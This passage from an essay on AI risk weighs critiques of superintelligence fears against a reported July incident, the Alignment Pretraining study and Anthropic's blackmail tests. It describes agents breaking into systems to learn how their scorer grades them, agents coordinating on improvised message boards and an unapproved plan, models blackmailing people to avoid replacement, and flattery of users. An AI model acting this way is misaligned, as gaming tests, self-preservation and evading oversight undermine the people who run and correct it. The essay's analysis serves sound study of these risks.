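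### Links the break-in does not reach

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management in Tunis, examines the argument for extinction drawn from I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom. It holds that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate, that this will produce a superintelligence, and that its goals will turn out to be lethal. El Louadi finds no case of any of these three steps. Attempts at self-improvement stalled after one or two rounds, human researchers designed every major advance, and performance rose smoothly with computing power, without a sudden acceleration. Spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

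The last comparison is weak, because no model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for most of those years no machine came close to being able to start one, so those years provide almost no evidence about whether one will happen.

El Louadi treats models' habit of flattering users as evidence against dangerous goals, because it shows too much deference to people rather than too little. But a model that flatters users is pursuing their approval instead of the truth, which is a mild form of misalignment. The July agents' fixation on their scorer looks like a more serious form.

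His paper says that the record shows "no autonomous agency". That claim was debatable in 2025, and it is very hard to defend now that agents have spent days assigning one another work and pursuing a plan nobody had approved. The incident doesn't undermine the rest of his critique. The agents were not superintelligent, were not redesigning themselves, and killed no one. They also failed. METR never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer, and they lost their access once Hugging Face noticed them, though OpenAI reported that agents later compromised more of its own systems.

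In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI companies are dangerous but superintelligence is not. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. He thinks the claim that AI will solve the problem by programming better versions of itself lets people avoid the technical details.

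One reader commented under the essay that the leading models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another replied that such tests measure knowledge rather than raw intelligence. If the first reader is right about the scores, it is risky to claim that a capability is many innovations away. But neither solving a test nor the July break-in shows that anyone can build a superintelligence.

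Newport blames the break-in on negligence. He compares OpenAI to a company that sends experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will finish the course without crashing. METR's findings partly support him, since OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had given many agents impossible tasks. But negligence doesn't rule out misalignment. OpenAI can be responsible for what its agents did, and how they behaved still matters. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not limited to one careless experiment.

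Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such companies, and he thinks they are reckless mainly because they sincerely believe in superintelligence. If he is right, a story about the future has already done harm by changing how engineers behave.

### Machines that have read the stories

Stories might also do harm more directly. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers, forum jokes about Skynet and research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. When a company then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on this text to predict what an AI assistant would do. If most of the AIs in the text turn on people, the model may do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

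Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report what they describe as the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading systems have. The versions differed in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9 per cent of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. The invented documents included science fiction, news stories, lectures and research papers.

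Tice and colleagues then asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 imagined situations. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in only one of the two groups of questions, so the other group shows whether what the models learned from the documents carried over to new situations.

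| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations the documents covered | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. It can't show that fiction is the cause, because the filter also removed news and research. The third row is much weaker evidence. Extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 per cent in the situations they described, and didn't raise it elsewhere. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent that a model would score by answering at random. The examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried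 over to new situations.

Commercial models go through further training to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions a simple form of this training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version trained on good examples then chose the bad answer 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already recognises. In other versions, however, documents about bad behaviour that came late in training left a lasting increase in bad choices. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and that they could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

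Anthropic has applied the same explanation to its blackmail tests. In May 2026, the technical post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported on the company's attempts to correct the behaviour. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as believing the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the technical post says the model "most likely" learned such behaviour through science fiction. A shorter version for the public, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved Claude's conduct, even though the stories were little like the tests. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training Claude to explain why some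 actions are better than others worked better than only showing it good behaviour.

This explanation is Anthropic's hypothesis about its own product, and Silicon Canals (2026) had to correct an article that presented it as proven. Silicon Canals also warns against reading too much into later models' perfect scores on the blackmail test, since those models may have been trained on descriptions of it. A model's better behaviour after training on good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the fault, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Anthropic also has an interest in the explanation, because it shifts some of the blame from the company to novelists, who didn't choose the training text or give the model access to anyone's email.

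### A prophecy that could help to fulfil itself

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that collapses because its customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A critic could truthfully have said on the first morning that the fear rested only on talk, but the customers would still have lost their savings by the evening.

AI could follow a similar course. People write stories about machines that resist being switched off, developers train a model on those stories, and someone gives the model tools and a task in a situation that resembles one of the plots. The model then does what an AI in such a story would do, but with real emails and servers. It doesn't have to want anything to do this, and may only be playing a part.

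This undermines the myth argument, which tries to discredit the fear of AI by tracing it to stories and works only if those stories have no connection with the truth. If the stories also make AI systems more dangerous, that connection exists, and a critic who traces the fear to *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* has found one of the causes of the danger. People who made the argument before language models existed could not have known that machines would learn from the same stories.

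The explanation also helps the critics, because if models behave badly by imitating stories, then bad behaviour is not an inevitable result of intelligence or of having goals, and developers can reduce it by changing what models read. Risk researchers who rely on instrumental convergence expect the problem to remain, because a goal can give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, whatever it has read. A highly capable agent trained on text without any rebellious machines would let people switch it off if the imitation explanation is right, and would often resist if instrumental convergence is right. Tice and colleagues' filtered model still made the harmful choice in 22 to 31 per cent of cases, but it is too small and too close to guessing for this result to settle the question.

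Stories explain the blackmail tests much better than they explain the break-in. Fiction often features an AI that learns it will be replaced and threatens the man responsible, but few stories involve hundreds of AIs breaking into a company to find out how someone will grade their test. Training that rewards models for passing tests is a more obvious possible cause of the break-in, although nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check.

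Risk researchers' own warnings are also in models' training data. Tice and colleagues include technical papers on deceptive AI in the writing they suspect of influencing models, and they based some of their test questions on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a machine takeover. Critics could therefore make a new charge of fear-mongering, that people who warn about AI help to bring about what they fear. The experiment gives this charge only slight support, and it gives researchers no reason to keep quiet. In many of the documents about well-behaved AI, the system considers the harmful action and rejects it. The model trained on those documents behaved far better than the one trained on almost nothing about AI.
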